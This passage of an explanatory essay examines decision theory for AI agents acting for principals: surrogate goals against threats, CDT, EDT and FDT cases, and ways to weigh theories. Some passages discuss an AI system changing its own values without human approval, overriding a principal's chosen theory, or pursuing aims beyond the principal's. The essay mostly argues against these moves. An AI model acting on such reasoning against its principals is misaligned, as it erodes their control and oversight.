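The experimenters also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody had made a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its user's resources saving other people's banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The plain prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when it could not. The plain prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. On balance, the experimenters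 favour the three-step procedure.

Before any of this worked, the experimenters had to change the prompts to correct the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and some took "burning money" figuratively, to mean wasting it.

In the experiments, the models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real shop might answer attack advertisements with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The experiments also had no live threatener, so they did not test whether a rival would believe that the agent had the surrogate goal and change its threat.

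### Whether the principal still needs a decision theory

A surrogate goal leaves the agent as willing to give way as it was before, so a principal can adopt one without deciding how willing the agent should be. That willingness still matters, though. Take the earlier model of threats, with a threatener whose predictions are right 95% of the time. If the threatener aims at the surrogate goal whenever there is one, the average losses are:

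| Agent's policy | No surrogate goal | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 38 | 38 |
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |

The goal doesn't help an agent that always yields, because nobody carries out a threat against it. For an agent that refuses, the goal removes the loss from threats that refusal failed to deter. The gap between the two policies therefore grows from 33 to 38, so the principal has as much reason as before to care whether the agent yields, as a CDT agent would, or refuses, as an updateless agent might.

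The table also illustrates a gap in the theory, which Oesterheld himself has pointed out. A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default it starts from, but not necessarily better than every other way of bargaining. In the table, an agent that yields and has a surrogate goal loses 38, while one that refuses and has no surrogate goal loses 5.

Whether an agent responds to a surrogate threat can depend on its decision theory. Suppose the shop's agent has no surrogate goal, but can work out that its owner would have benefited from giving it one. If the rival threatens to burn $100, a CDT agent ignores the threat. An updateless agent may take it as seriously as a threat of advertisements, if that was the best policy before the rival chose what to threaten. Baumann notes that such an agent needs no change of goals. A shop owner who accepts CDT can get the same result by installing the surrogate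 goal early and visibly, because this causes the rival to change its threat. The owner's decision theory therefore matters less when the owner prepares in advance, but an agent that was not given the goal still has to rely on its own theory.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof also depends on which decision theory the delegates follow. Its first assumption implies that two delegates in a prisoner's dilemma will defect, but two EDT agents will cooperate if they are similar enough. The proof doesn't cover such delegates, though some of the improvements might still work for them.

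One open question in CLR's agenda is which attitudes to decision theory would give AI systems a reason to use these improvements. DiGiovanni adds that such attitudes do not correct themselves, so the attitudes of early systems, or of the people who build them, could shape what later systems do.

### Higher demands and opponents who opt out

A country that expects war to be harmless may press its claims harder, just as someone with fire insurance may take less care with candles. Suppose Aliceland expects to play the unarmed version of the game, so it raises its chance of demanding the desert from 1/4 to 1/2. If Bobbesia then declines to join, keeps its army, and still demands the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of war doubles from 1/16 to 1/8, and Bobbesia's average payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

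Bobbesia will want some assurance against this before it joins. DiGiovanni discusses two possible conditions. The first is that Aliceland's demands must be the same as if Bobbesia had not joined. The second is that they must be the same as if Aliceland had known all along that Bobbesia would not join. If Aliceland demands the desert half the time whether or not Bobbesia joins, but only because it hoped for an agreement, it meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary. For the shop, that condition would mean that the owner must not respond to the agent's surrogate goal by taking on riskier quarrels.

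An opponent might also opt out deliberately and bargain harder against anyone who has joined. The result about renegotiation programs assumes that players do not expect this. The argument for this assumption is that opponents have no reason to bargain harder against a player who offers a milder fallback only to those who don't. DiGiovanni concedes that opponents may respond to cruder signals, such as whether a player uses these improvements at all. One of the published programs also offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, and he thinks it needs reworking.

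### Commitments that come too early

An agent can rule out a safe improvement by making an incompatible commitment first. For example, if it has committed to fighting whenever the other side refuses its demand, it cannot later agree to a simulated war instead. Commitment races make early commitments like this more likely.

The order of commitments can matter even when nothing is formally ruled out. An agent that already has a surrogate goal minds burned money as much as attack advertisements, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An owner who fixes the agent's demands first, knowing the surrogate goal will come later, lacks that reason. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if they come before any other bargaining commitment.

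Developers might also block surrogate goals by accident, through a safety rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The system then could not adopt a surrogate goal when it was unable to reach anyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that situation and thinks it would add very little risk. But the system would have to judge for itself what counts as a surrogate goal, and developers may reasonably prefer to install one themselves while they can still inspect it.

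CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it isn't confident enough to leave the matter alone. It plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. When the agenda appeared in April 2026, DiGiovanni had found that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR has since published a first short report on models' willingness to make irreversible commitments and is building a benchmark, but a shortage of staff is holding the work back.

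## Whether a decision theory is the principal's preference or a matter of correctness

Who should settle an agent's decision theory depends partly on whether the question is one of correctness, like whether 7 × 8 is 56, or of preference, like whether the principal wants a window seat. An agent asks its principal about the second kind of question but not the first.

Realists think there is a fact about which act best serves an agent's aims, given its beliefs. If so, knowing that fact is part of being competent. A shopkeeper who asks for the total of an invoice wants the correct total, even if bad at sums, and a principal who wants money presumably wants the correct theory of how to get it. Realists disagree about Newcomb's problem. Lewis and Joyce defended CDT as the right account of rational choice, while Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper on FDT "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality".

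Anti-realists think there is no fact about which decision theory is correct. Allan Gibbard, who helped develop causal decision theory, later gave one basis for this view in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He argued that someone who calls an act rational is expressing acceptance of norms that permit it, not describing the act. Gibbard's view does not by itself make the choice of decision theory the principal's, because an agent that accepts evidential norms could go on expressing them. That conclusion also requires the premise that an agent should defer to its principal on whatever the facts leave open.

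A third view bases the choice of decision theory on the agent's role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate them. On this view, an agent's decision theory could be one of the standards for its role, as confidentiality is for lawyers.

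### Why the richer choosers don't settle it

The best-known argument that one-boxing is objectively correct is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the fair comparison is between people who faced the same boxes, and among them those who took both got $1,000 more. On this account, the one-boxers were richer only because they had better options. EDT and CDT disagree about which comparison is the right one, so pointing to the winnings can't settle the dispute.

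An unrestricted test of which theory's followers get rich would also fail, because a government could torture everyone who believed in FDT. A critic of FDT gives this example in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. Someone replying there points out that one can invent such a world for any theory, and says that FDT wins on "fair" problems. Roughly, a fair problem rewards people for what they do or would do, whatever theory led them to it. Newcomb's problem is fair by that standard, but a causal theorist can still complain that two-boxers hardly ever get the chance to win the million.

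### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) voluntarily loses money, although it could walk away. In Newcomb's problem, by comparison, a two-boxer never pays to play.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer has no coin or other source of chance that the seller can't foresee. The table shows the buyer's gain.

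| Seller predicted | Buy first box | Buy second box | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | −$1 | $2 | $0 |
| Second box | $2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Neither | $2 | $2 | $0 |

CDT treats the prediction as fixed. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's probabilities for the three rows:

Chance that the first box is full: *p*₀ + *p*₂

Chance that the second box is full: *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two chances sum to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. By CDT's reckoning, buying that box gains at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So the CDT agent buys a box. But whichever box it buys is full only when the seller was wrong:

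Average result of buying: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses this last figure from the start and declines. The better-options reply is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is best whatever they contain. Here, no box is the best choice in every row of the table, and three times out of four the buyer would have done better by declining. A causal theorist can correctly answer that someone who declines has usually left two full boxes behind, because the seller foresaw the refusal. But the seller probably expected a person inclined to go back for the $2 to buy.

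In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer who can't bind himself on Monday expects to buy on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would use CDT on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, an EDT principal would pay $0.20 to keep a CDT agent away from the seller if the principal could not give the agent new instructions.

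A CDT principal would not benefit from being able to instruct the agent. On Monday, the principal would regard Sunday's prediction as settled and order the agent to buy whichever box looked more likely to be full, losing $0.25 on average. The principal would tell the agent to leave both boxes alone only if giving the instruction before Sunday.

### What causal theorists can reply

The seller does not need to predict very accurately, which weakens the possible objection that no one can predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 but actually loses about $0.055 on average. Most people are more predictable than that even when they don't want to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that has reportedly played 2.2 million rounds against people and won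 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has read its code, she can predict it perfectly.

A buyer who could secretly toss a coin to choose a box would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to picking a box, so an agent can follow CDT and never toss one. A seller who can see the coin could also empty both boxes when the buyer takes it out, which would give a CDT agent a causal reason to put it away.

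Another possibility is to repair the theory by having the buyer take several sets of probabilities seriously and judge each option by the least favourable one. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better on every set. This seems the most promising repair, although it gives up the standard assumption that an agent assigns each event a single probability.

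Under a different repair, the agent follows the policy that CDT would have chosen before the agent's first decision. This avoids the $0.20 payment but not the original loss, and it lets a trivial early decision change what the agent does later. Suppose the agent's first decision, on Thursday, is whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box, because its first decision came before the scan. If it had no decision to make on Thursday, it might take both.

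Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case devastating for orthodox CDT, and it does count heavily against using plain CDT in an agent that strangers can study. But a realist who gives up CDT because it loses money can't simply adopt EDT, which loses money to a different trick. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether the scandal is real and reads the system's code. Suppose she demands $100 million in a message that she sends only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the message arrives, paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, so EDT pays.

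Average loss for a system that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Average loss for a system that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

CDT refuses, because the payment would have no effect on the scandal.

### Objections to functional decision theory

FDT leaves the boxes alone and refuses the researcher's demand, which a realist might count in its favor, but its critics say it gives absurd advice in other cases. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill asks the reader to imagine two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the reader would take the right box. If she had predicted the left, she would have put nothing in either box. She errs once in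 a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note explaining all this.

FDT recommends taking the left box, even though it contains the bomb. As a policy, taking the right box costs $100 every time, while taking the left box causes a death once in 10²⁴ cases. Taking the left box therefore has the lower expected cost unless a life is worth more than $10²⁶. But the chooser can see the bomb, so an AI agent that followed FDT here for a principal would kill the principal to save $100.

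Defenders of FDT answer that almost nobody who would take the left box ever finds a bomb in it. They also compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people accept that the traveller should pay for a rescue that has already happened. The two cases are similar in structure, but someone could reasonably conclude that FDT's reasoning doesn't justify paying for the rescue either.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. If two calculators use different symbols for the same number, whether they compute the same function depends on how someone reads the display. FDT's advice depends on such facts. The same question arises in practice for two agents that run one model with different prompts.

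Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, starts from what he calls standard lore in decision theory, that people are sometimes better off being irrational. If so, ending up richer doesn't prove that someone chose well. He also describes a problem in which people who follow FDT have much worse lives than people who follow CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while CDT recommends against it because he already exists.

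*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. There may still be a right answer, but an agent that tried to apply the correct theory the way it applies arithmetic would in practice apply whichever theory its training had made attractive.

### If no fact settles it

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) give the second view some support in *Winning isn't enough*, where they argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about what to believe or do. Either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as winning, or "winning" is tacitly defined by an objective that has nothing to do with the person's own goals unless one makes substantive further assumptions. Newcomb's problem is an example, because each side can choose a comparison on which it wins.

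But they think people also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor in the theory of knowledge. A causal decision theorist could propose one for decisions, that one should never take an option that is worse than another in every state of the world one can't affect. If some principle of this kind is correct, a principal who rejects it is making a mistake, even though nobody could detect the mistake from a record of winnings. So their argument weakens the usual case for realism but doesn't establish the anti-realist's claim.

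Anti-realists can point to attitudes to risk as a precedent. Suppose an agent can accept $40 for its principal or toss a coin for a chance at $100. The toss is worth $50 on average, yet plenty of sensible people would take the $40. An agent that gambled on their behalf because it thought them timid would serve them badly. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán treat risk attitudes as something an agent should match to its user. Like a decision theory, a risk attitude can change what someone chooses without changing their beliefs about the facts.

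A decision theory differs from an attitude to risk in two ways. People learn their own attitude to risk by buying insurance and losing bets, while few have ever knowingly faced a Newcomb-like problem. A cautious person who takes the $40 can also remain content with it, but the CDT buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he has paid his dollar, because he then has evidence that his box is empty. Neal finds a similar instability in a version of Newcomb's problem where the chooser also bets on whether the predictor was right. As a CDT agent leans towards taking one box, its beliefs shift, and taking both starts to look better.

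Someone who favours causal decision theory usually favours it as a means to other things. A principal who says "reason causally" probably believes this will make the most money, and would withdraw the instruction if persuaded otherwise. By contrast, a cautious person who prefers a certain $40 to a coin flip may still want the $40 after learning that the flip is worth more on average. So even if no fact makes one decision theory correct, an agent should treat its principal's choice of theory more like an opinion about how to succeed than like a taste, and the principal may want the agent to question it.

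Letting every principal choose also causes trouble when principals affect one another. If each of the two farmers picks a theory for their own agent at the well, taking the other's pick as given, the farmers face the dilemma instead of their agents. Overdrawing brings in more water whatever the neighbour's agent does, so both farmers pick CDT and get 30 units each.

### Standards that come with the role

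A standard that both farmers' agents had to follow would give each farmer 50. This is the best argument for the third view, because it doesn't require anyone to know which decision theory is correct. The farmers can agree for ordinary causal reasons that copies of one model should show restraint with each other, as they might agree on a limit on pumping.

American lawyers must follow their clients' decisions about the aims of a case and consult them about the means. The client decides whether to accept a settlement, and the rule doesn't resolve whether a settlement is an aim or a means. A standard for AI agents could likewise specify who decides how to treat copies, predictors and threats, without settling whether those decisions are matters of preference or correctness.

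One possible standard comes from *Acausal safety*, a Manifund funding proposal by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen. They suggest that a language model could usefully check whether it would be worse if all its instances gave their users the same recommendation. Suppose 200 people ask one assistant where to eat tonight, and the town has five restaurants with room for 40 each. Dinner at the best is worth 10 and at the others 8. If every instance recommends the best, 40 people get in and the other 160 get nothing, so the average is 2. If the instances spread their users evenly, the average is 8.4. A user might not mind that their assistant reasons about all its users at once, as long as it doesn't regularly send them to the worse places for other people's benefit.

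The third view is weakest where the people negotiating a standard leave someone out. For example, two sellers whose agents "cooperate with copies" may be running a cartel, and their customers, who had no say, would object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include everyone with a stake, but no such negotiation about decision theory has taken place. Until one does, suppliers will largely define the agent's role themselves. Roles are also vague about rare cases, such as what an assistant should do when an open box contains a bomb.

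### Whether reflection would correct a wrong start

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argue in their proposal that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision theory. CDT and the theory it would design for its successors are self-consistent, they say, so a system that leans towards them can get stuck. An agent that can influence its own future theory judges the options by its present one. They add that the same holds for other decision theories. If they are right, a realist can't assume that a capable agent will fix a bad first theory the way it would fix bad arithmetic.

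A CDT agent would design a theory called Son of CDT. An agent that follows this theory still takes both boxes if the predictor studied only the agent's maker. A comment on *Can you control the past*, an essay about Newcomb's problem, makes the same point about two people who trust CDT and consider committing immediately to taking one box, just in case. Under their new theory, they would still ignore any correlation that existed before they changed.

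Losing money might not lead an agent to correct its decision theory either. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday has noticed the danger and avoided the worst of it without doubting CDT. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales rejects the related inference that sophisticated systems will maximise expected utility because they are unlikely to be exploitable. CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility, so his paper doesn't decide between them, but it gives a reason not to infer how a system chooses from how competent it is.

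Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent survive when it can modify itself, and includes several updateless theories. He wants such results for safety, so that a system won't remove its own safeguards. But surviving self-modification is not evidence that a decision theory is correct, since a mistaken theory that survived would be just as durable.

A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulated copy can take one box without abandoning CDT, but whether it does depends on how it counts the possibilities. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that is right 75% of the time and starts by tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. An agent facing the choice could be the original after heads, the original after tails or the copy. Suppose the agent cares about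 what the original receives, and the transparent box holds $400,000.

| | Gain from taking one box, if the agent is the copy | Gain from taking both, if it is an original |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the copy is 1/3 | 1/3 × $1,000,000 ≈ $333,000 | 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $267,000 |
| Chance of being the copy is 1/4 | 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 | 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000 |

The first row treats the three possibilities as equally likely, and the second gives heads half the probability and splits the rest. Taking one box is the better policy beforehand, worth $750,000 against $650,000, but the CDT agent does so only under the first way of counting. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a generalised version of that count, the best policy is one that CDT allows, provided the environment depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy. When the dependence has sudden jumps, sometimes no reasonable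 way of counting works. An agent would also have to accept that it might be a simulation, even when the predictor may never have run one.

An AI system may still be able to change its mind through argument, as people do. On DTBench, models that understood decision theory better tended to agree more with EDT, though that could reflect either better reasoning or the opinions in the text they learned from. In the Kimi experiment, training on a few simple games moved a model's stated views away from EDT, which suggests that a developer can't count on reflection to outweigh training.

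### When the principal picks a theory the agent rejects

Suppose a shop owner reads a fair account of the dispute and tells an agent to use causal decision theory, which the agent considers mistaken. The next day, the seller with the two boxes turns up.

If there is a correct theory and the agent has it, the instruction resembles an order to buy from a supplier the owner wrongly thinks is cheapest. The agent should say that it expects the purchase to lose $0.25. But being right about how to achieve the owner's goal would not give it authority over the owner's money. An accountant who finds an error in a client's method points it out, and may refuse to sign the accounts, but doesn't secretly file different figures. If the owner has heard the objection and still wants the box, the agent should buy it or openly decline the job. The agent should also be less confident in its theory than in arithmetic,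 because some experts reject the theory.

If no theory is correct, the agent has no error to report, and it should follow the instruction. It should still mention the expected loss, an estimate the owner will agree with once the dollar is spent. But the agent's explanation may determine what the owner chooses. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen expect early AI systems to have a lot of influence here, because most people know little about decision theory and can consult a language model more easily than an expert. The agent could say that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to hold $3, or that three buyers in four get an empty box. Both statements are true, but an agent that gave only one would largely be making the choice for the owner.

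If the agent's role settles the question, the answer depends on who else the choice affects. Only the owner can lose money to the seller, so a sensible standard would let the owner overrule the agent, as a client can turn down a settlement the lawyer recommends. At the well, the neighbour's water is also at stake, so a standard might forbid the agent to overdraw while its copy is holding back, whatever theory its farmer prefers. A farmer who disliked that rule could look for an agent from another supplier, and the neighbour would then have good reason to ask who supplied it.

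## Acting for a principal whose decision theory is unsettled

Unlike the shop owner who chose causal decision theory, most principals will never tell the agent which decision theory to use. Suppose the director of a medical charity sends an agent to obtain supplies, and the deal turns out to be Newcomb-like. She may have a firm view about decision theory that the agent hasn't heard. This is ordinary ignorance about a person's views, and the agent might resolve it by reading her old emails or asking her a single question.

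The agent may also be unsure which theory is correct. The director can't help with this unless she knows more decision theory than the agent does, and the same doubt will remain when the agent works for someone else. Alternatively, the director may have no view for the agent to discover. An estimate that she is "60% likely to favour EDT" can then only be a forecast of what she would say if pressed for an answer.

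An agent could be nearly certain that the director accepts CDT and still doubt that CDT is correct. Only her view counts if the choice of theory is a preference, but the agent's doubt also counts if the choice can be correct or incorrect.

### Weighing theories by confidence

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposed taking this kind of uncertainty into account when choosing. The agent works out how good each act is according to each theory, multiplies by its confidence in that theory, and adds up the results:

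Value of *a* = C(EDT) × V_EDT(*a*) + C(CDT) × V_CDT(*a*)

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better by $979,000 according to EDT, and taking both is better by $1,000 according to CDT. If *c* is the agent's confidence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, it should take one box when

*c* × $979,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which holds once *c* is above about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure of CDT would therefore take one box.

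The threshold is this low only because of the prizes. At the well, if an agent thinks its copy is 90% likely to act as it does, then according to EDT it gains 11 units by holding back. If it also thinks the neighbour's agent is equally likely to hold back or overdraw, then according to CDT it gains 25 units by overdrawing. The agent should then hold back only if its confidence in EDT is above 25/36, or about 69%.

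MacAskill supports the approach with two cases. In the first, the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems foolish. In the second, the opaque box holds a million doses and the gum under the same condition, and the transparent box holds another million doses. Leaving the transparent box seems foolish. Someone who gave weight to both EDT and CDT would take one box in the first case and both in the second, while someone certain of either theory would make the same choice in each.

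People's choices seem to move in this direction. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) mentions a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT. So a director who takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the second is not necessarily confused.

MacAskill thinks the approach strengthens the case for CDT. If someone is drawn to taking only one box when it may hold a million dollars, they might have only slight confidence in EDT, but the size of the prize gives it more weight.

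### Putting two theories on one scale

The 0.1% threshold depends on counting a dollar in EDT's calculation the same as a dollar in CDT's. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the theories differ in which probabilities they use, not in how they value outcomes. A principal who wants money therefore values each outcome the same under either theory.

An agent could instead rescale each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under both. The theories would then have equal stakes in every choice between two acts, so the agent would follow whichever it found more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 50%. The shared scale seems better for money, because rescaling ignores the fact that one mistake costs $979,000 and the other $1,000. A principal who is told that an agent is 90% confident in CDT also needs to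 know how it compares the stakes to predict what it will do.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues combine the shared scale with a claim about how many similar choosers exist. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of the cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. Each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

EDT, one box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

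EDT, both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

According to EDT, 8.8 lives are at stake, and according to CDT, one life is. An agent with 1% confidence in EDT and 99% in CDT would take both boxes, because 1% of 8.8 is less than 99% of 1.

Suppose other agents face the same problem and tend to choose alike. If one agent takes a single box, that is evidence that the others do too, and that their patients will also get ten doses. EDT counts those lives and CDT does not, because the first agent's choice doesn't cause the others'. To outweigh 99% confidence in CDT, the stakes for EDT must grow by a factor of 11.25. Twelve agents that always chose alike would be enough. So would 1,025 others if one agent's taking a single box raised the probability that each of them did the same by one percentage point. MacAskill and colleagues think the future could contain far more such agents. They conclude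 that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if CDT seems much more likely to be correct.

The wager requires an altruist, which limits its use for an agent with a principal. A farmer who wants water for one farm gains nothing when distant agents do well, so those agents don't change the farmer's stakes. The wager suits the charity director better. If a dozen charities ran copies of one model that always chose alike, and she cared about all their patients equally, the wager would work without any appeal to the distant future. But if she cared only about her own patients, an agent that counted the other charities' patients would be replacing her aims with its own.

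Similar agents with opposite aims would reduce EDT's stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a chooser playing for charity whose evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The chooser's transparent box holds $10,000 and the opaque one $20,000 or nothing. EDT's stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's remain at $10,000. They use the case to show that a shared scale doesn't always favour EDT, but they think harmful twins are unlikely to cancel out helpful ones, because an exact balance would be a coincidence. That reply is insufficient, because an agent that can't tell which group is larger gets no evidence from its own choice about whether the total effect is good or bad.

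### Fanaticism, infinite worlds and regress

The wager can lead an agent to act on a theory it thinks is almost certainly false. If the agent has one-in-a-billion confidence in EDT, about 11 billion weakly correlated agents would be enough to make taking one box the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so only about one in a million of those people would have to face such a problem. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of an enormous gain to a certain modest one.

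Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Someone who avoids it has to turn down attractive trade-offs, and may have to rank options differently depending on remote events that no choice could affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. This is a serious reply for someone choosing for themselves, but it is less useful to an agent, because a principal who isn't a fanatic has not agreed to let the agent sacrifice a likely benefit for a theory that both consider almost certainly wrong.

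If the universe is infinite, the wager also has trouble comparing the two choices. Infinitely many similar agents would save infinitely many people whether they took one box or two, so ordinary addition gives the same total either way. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by comparing the expected value inside larger and larger regions around the chooser. But under this method, moving the same people to different places can change which act is better, even if nobody's life goes better or worse. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will probably have to accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked at all, and the wager may then have no answer.

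The regress arises even when a single agent faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in CDT. It is also 60% sure that it should follow its favourite theory and 40% sure that it should weigh the theories by their stakes. Following its favourite theory means taking both boxes, and weighing means taking one. The agent could settle that disagreement by following its favourite method or by weighing the two methods, but these options again lead to different choices. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it. In practice an agent has to stop at some level, and whoever builds it chooses that level.

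### Why updateless reasoning is harder to weigh

MacAskill and colleagues say the wager also covers someone torn between CDT and FDT, because FDT takes account of correlations that CDT ignores. But FDT is usually updateless as well. In MacDermott and colleagues' scheme of six theories, "EDT" and "CDT" refer to the versions that update, and "FDT" to a version that doesn't. An agent with 30% credence in evidential reasoning still has to divide that 30% between an updateless version, which pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and a version that updates, which doesn't pay.

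Even with the confidence levels fixed, the stakes are hard to compare across decision theories. In the earlier threat, yielding means a loss of 40, an executed threat means a loss of 100, and the threatener predicts the agent's response with 95% accuracy. Once the threat has arrived, CDT and EDT favour yielding by 60. Updateless reasoning favours refusing by 33, because a policy of yielding loses 38 on average and a policy of refusing loses 5. The 33 is an average over everything that might have happened, including no threat, while the 60 is the extra loss from refusing in the situation the agent is actually in.

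The agent could discount the 60 by the chance of ending up in that situation. But that chance is 95% for an agent that yields and 5% for one that refuses, and the agent is still deciding whether to yield.

| How the agent counts the 60 it would save by yielding | Confidence in updateless reasoning needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| In full | 65% |
| At the 95% chance a yielder has of being threatened | 63% |
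| At the 5% chance a refuser has of being threatened | 8% |

The weighing method doesn't determine which row is right. An updateless theorist would say that the agent should have done the weighing before the threat arrived. Partial confidence in updateless reasoning also doesn't partly deter threats. An agent that is 50% confident in it and uses the first row will yield every time, and a threatener who predicts this will treat it like any other agent that yields.

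### Acting only on common ground

An agent could instead act by itself only where the theories agree, which covers nearly all its work, and do nothing where they disagree. But doing nothing is often what one of the theories recommends, as with leaving the pump alone at the well or ignoring a ransom demand, which is the same as refusing it.

The agent can more usefully look for terms on which the theories would agree. If the farmers can sign a contract after all, a penalty of more than 30 units for overdrawing makes restraint better whatever the neighbour's agent does. CDT, EDT and updateless reasoning then all recommend restraint, so the agent doesn't need to know what the farmer thinks of any of them. This requires time to negotiate and a counterparty who will sign.

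### Bargaining between the theories

When the agent has several decisions to make, it can treat the theories as parties that trade concessions. Suppose it has equal confidence in EDT and CDT and faces Newcomb's problem twice, the second time with $970,000 in the transparent box. In the second problem, CDT favors taking both boxes by $970,000, while EDT favors taking one by only $10,000. The agent could toss a coin each time to decide which theory to follow, or it could take one box in the first problem and both in the second.

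| | Average loss according to EDT | Average loss according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each problem | $494,500 | $485,500 |
| One box first, then both | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Both theories rank the trade above the coin tosses, and the agent never has to compare a dollar on one theory with a dollar on the other. A bargain can also limit fanaticism, if a theory with a billionth of the support gets only a billionth of the influence. But the result depends on the fallback used if the theories fail to agree, here a coin toss, and someone has to choose it. There is also nothing to trade when there is only one decision. A principal would also find it hard to check whether the agent had bargained fairly for a theory the principal had never heard of.

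### A default that everyone can read

A supplier can also choose a rule in advance and publish it, for example that its agents show restraint toward copies of themselves and refer every threat to the principal. If the principal has no view on decision theory, this is more honest than the supplier pretending to have discovered one. The principal can change the setting or buy another agent without having to follow an argument about infinite worlds.

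Publishing the rule also lets counterparties respond to it. That helps when the rule makes the agent easier to trust, but not when the rule is "pay any credible threat under $10,000". A supplier may therefore have to hide some rules from counterparties, which is difficult when any counterparty can become a customer.

A principal's silence isn't enough to justify a default decision rule. Someone who clicked past a page of settings has not accepted the risk that a threat will be carried out. The case for a default is strongest when the possible loss is small or the principal has seen an example of what the rule would do.

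### Handing the choice back

The agent can also ask the principal to decide. The value of asking depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it is 90% sure that the director holds CDT and 10% sure that she holds EDT, weighing the theories leads it to take one box. It expects that to be a $1,000 mistake nine times in ten, so asking her is worth up to $900. If she has no view, the agent can't learn one by asking, but asking still lets her take responsibility for the choice.

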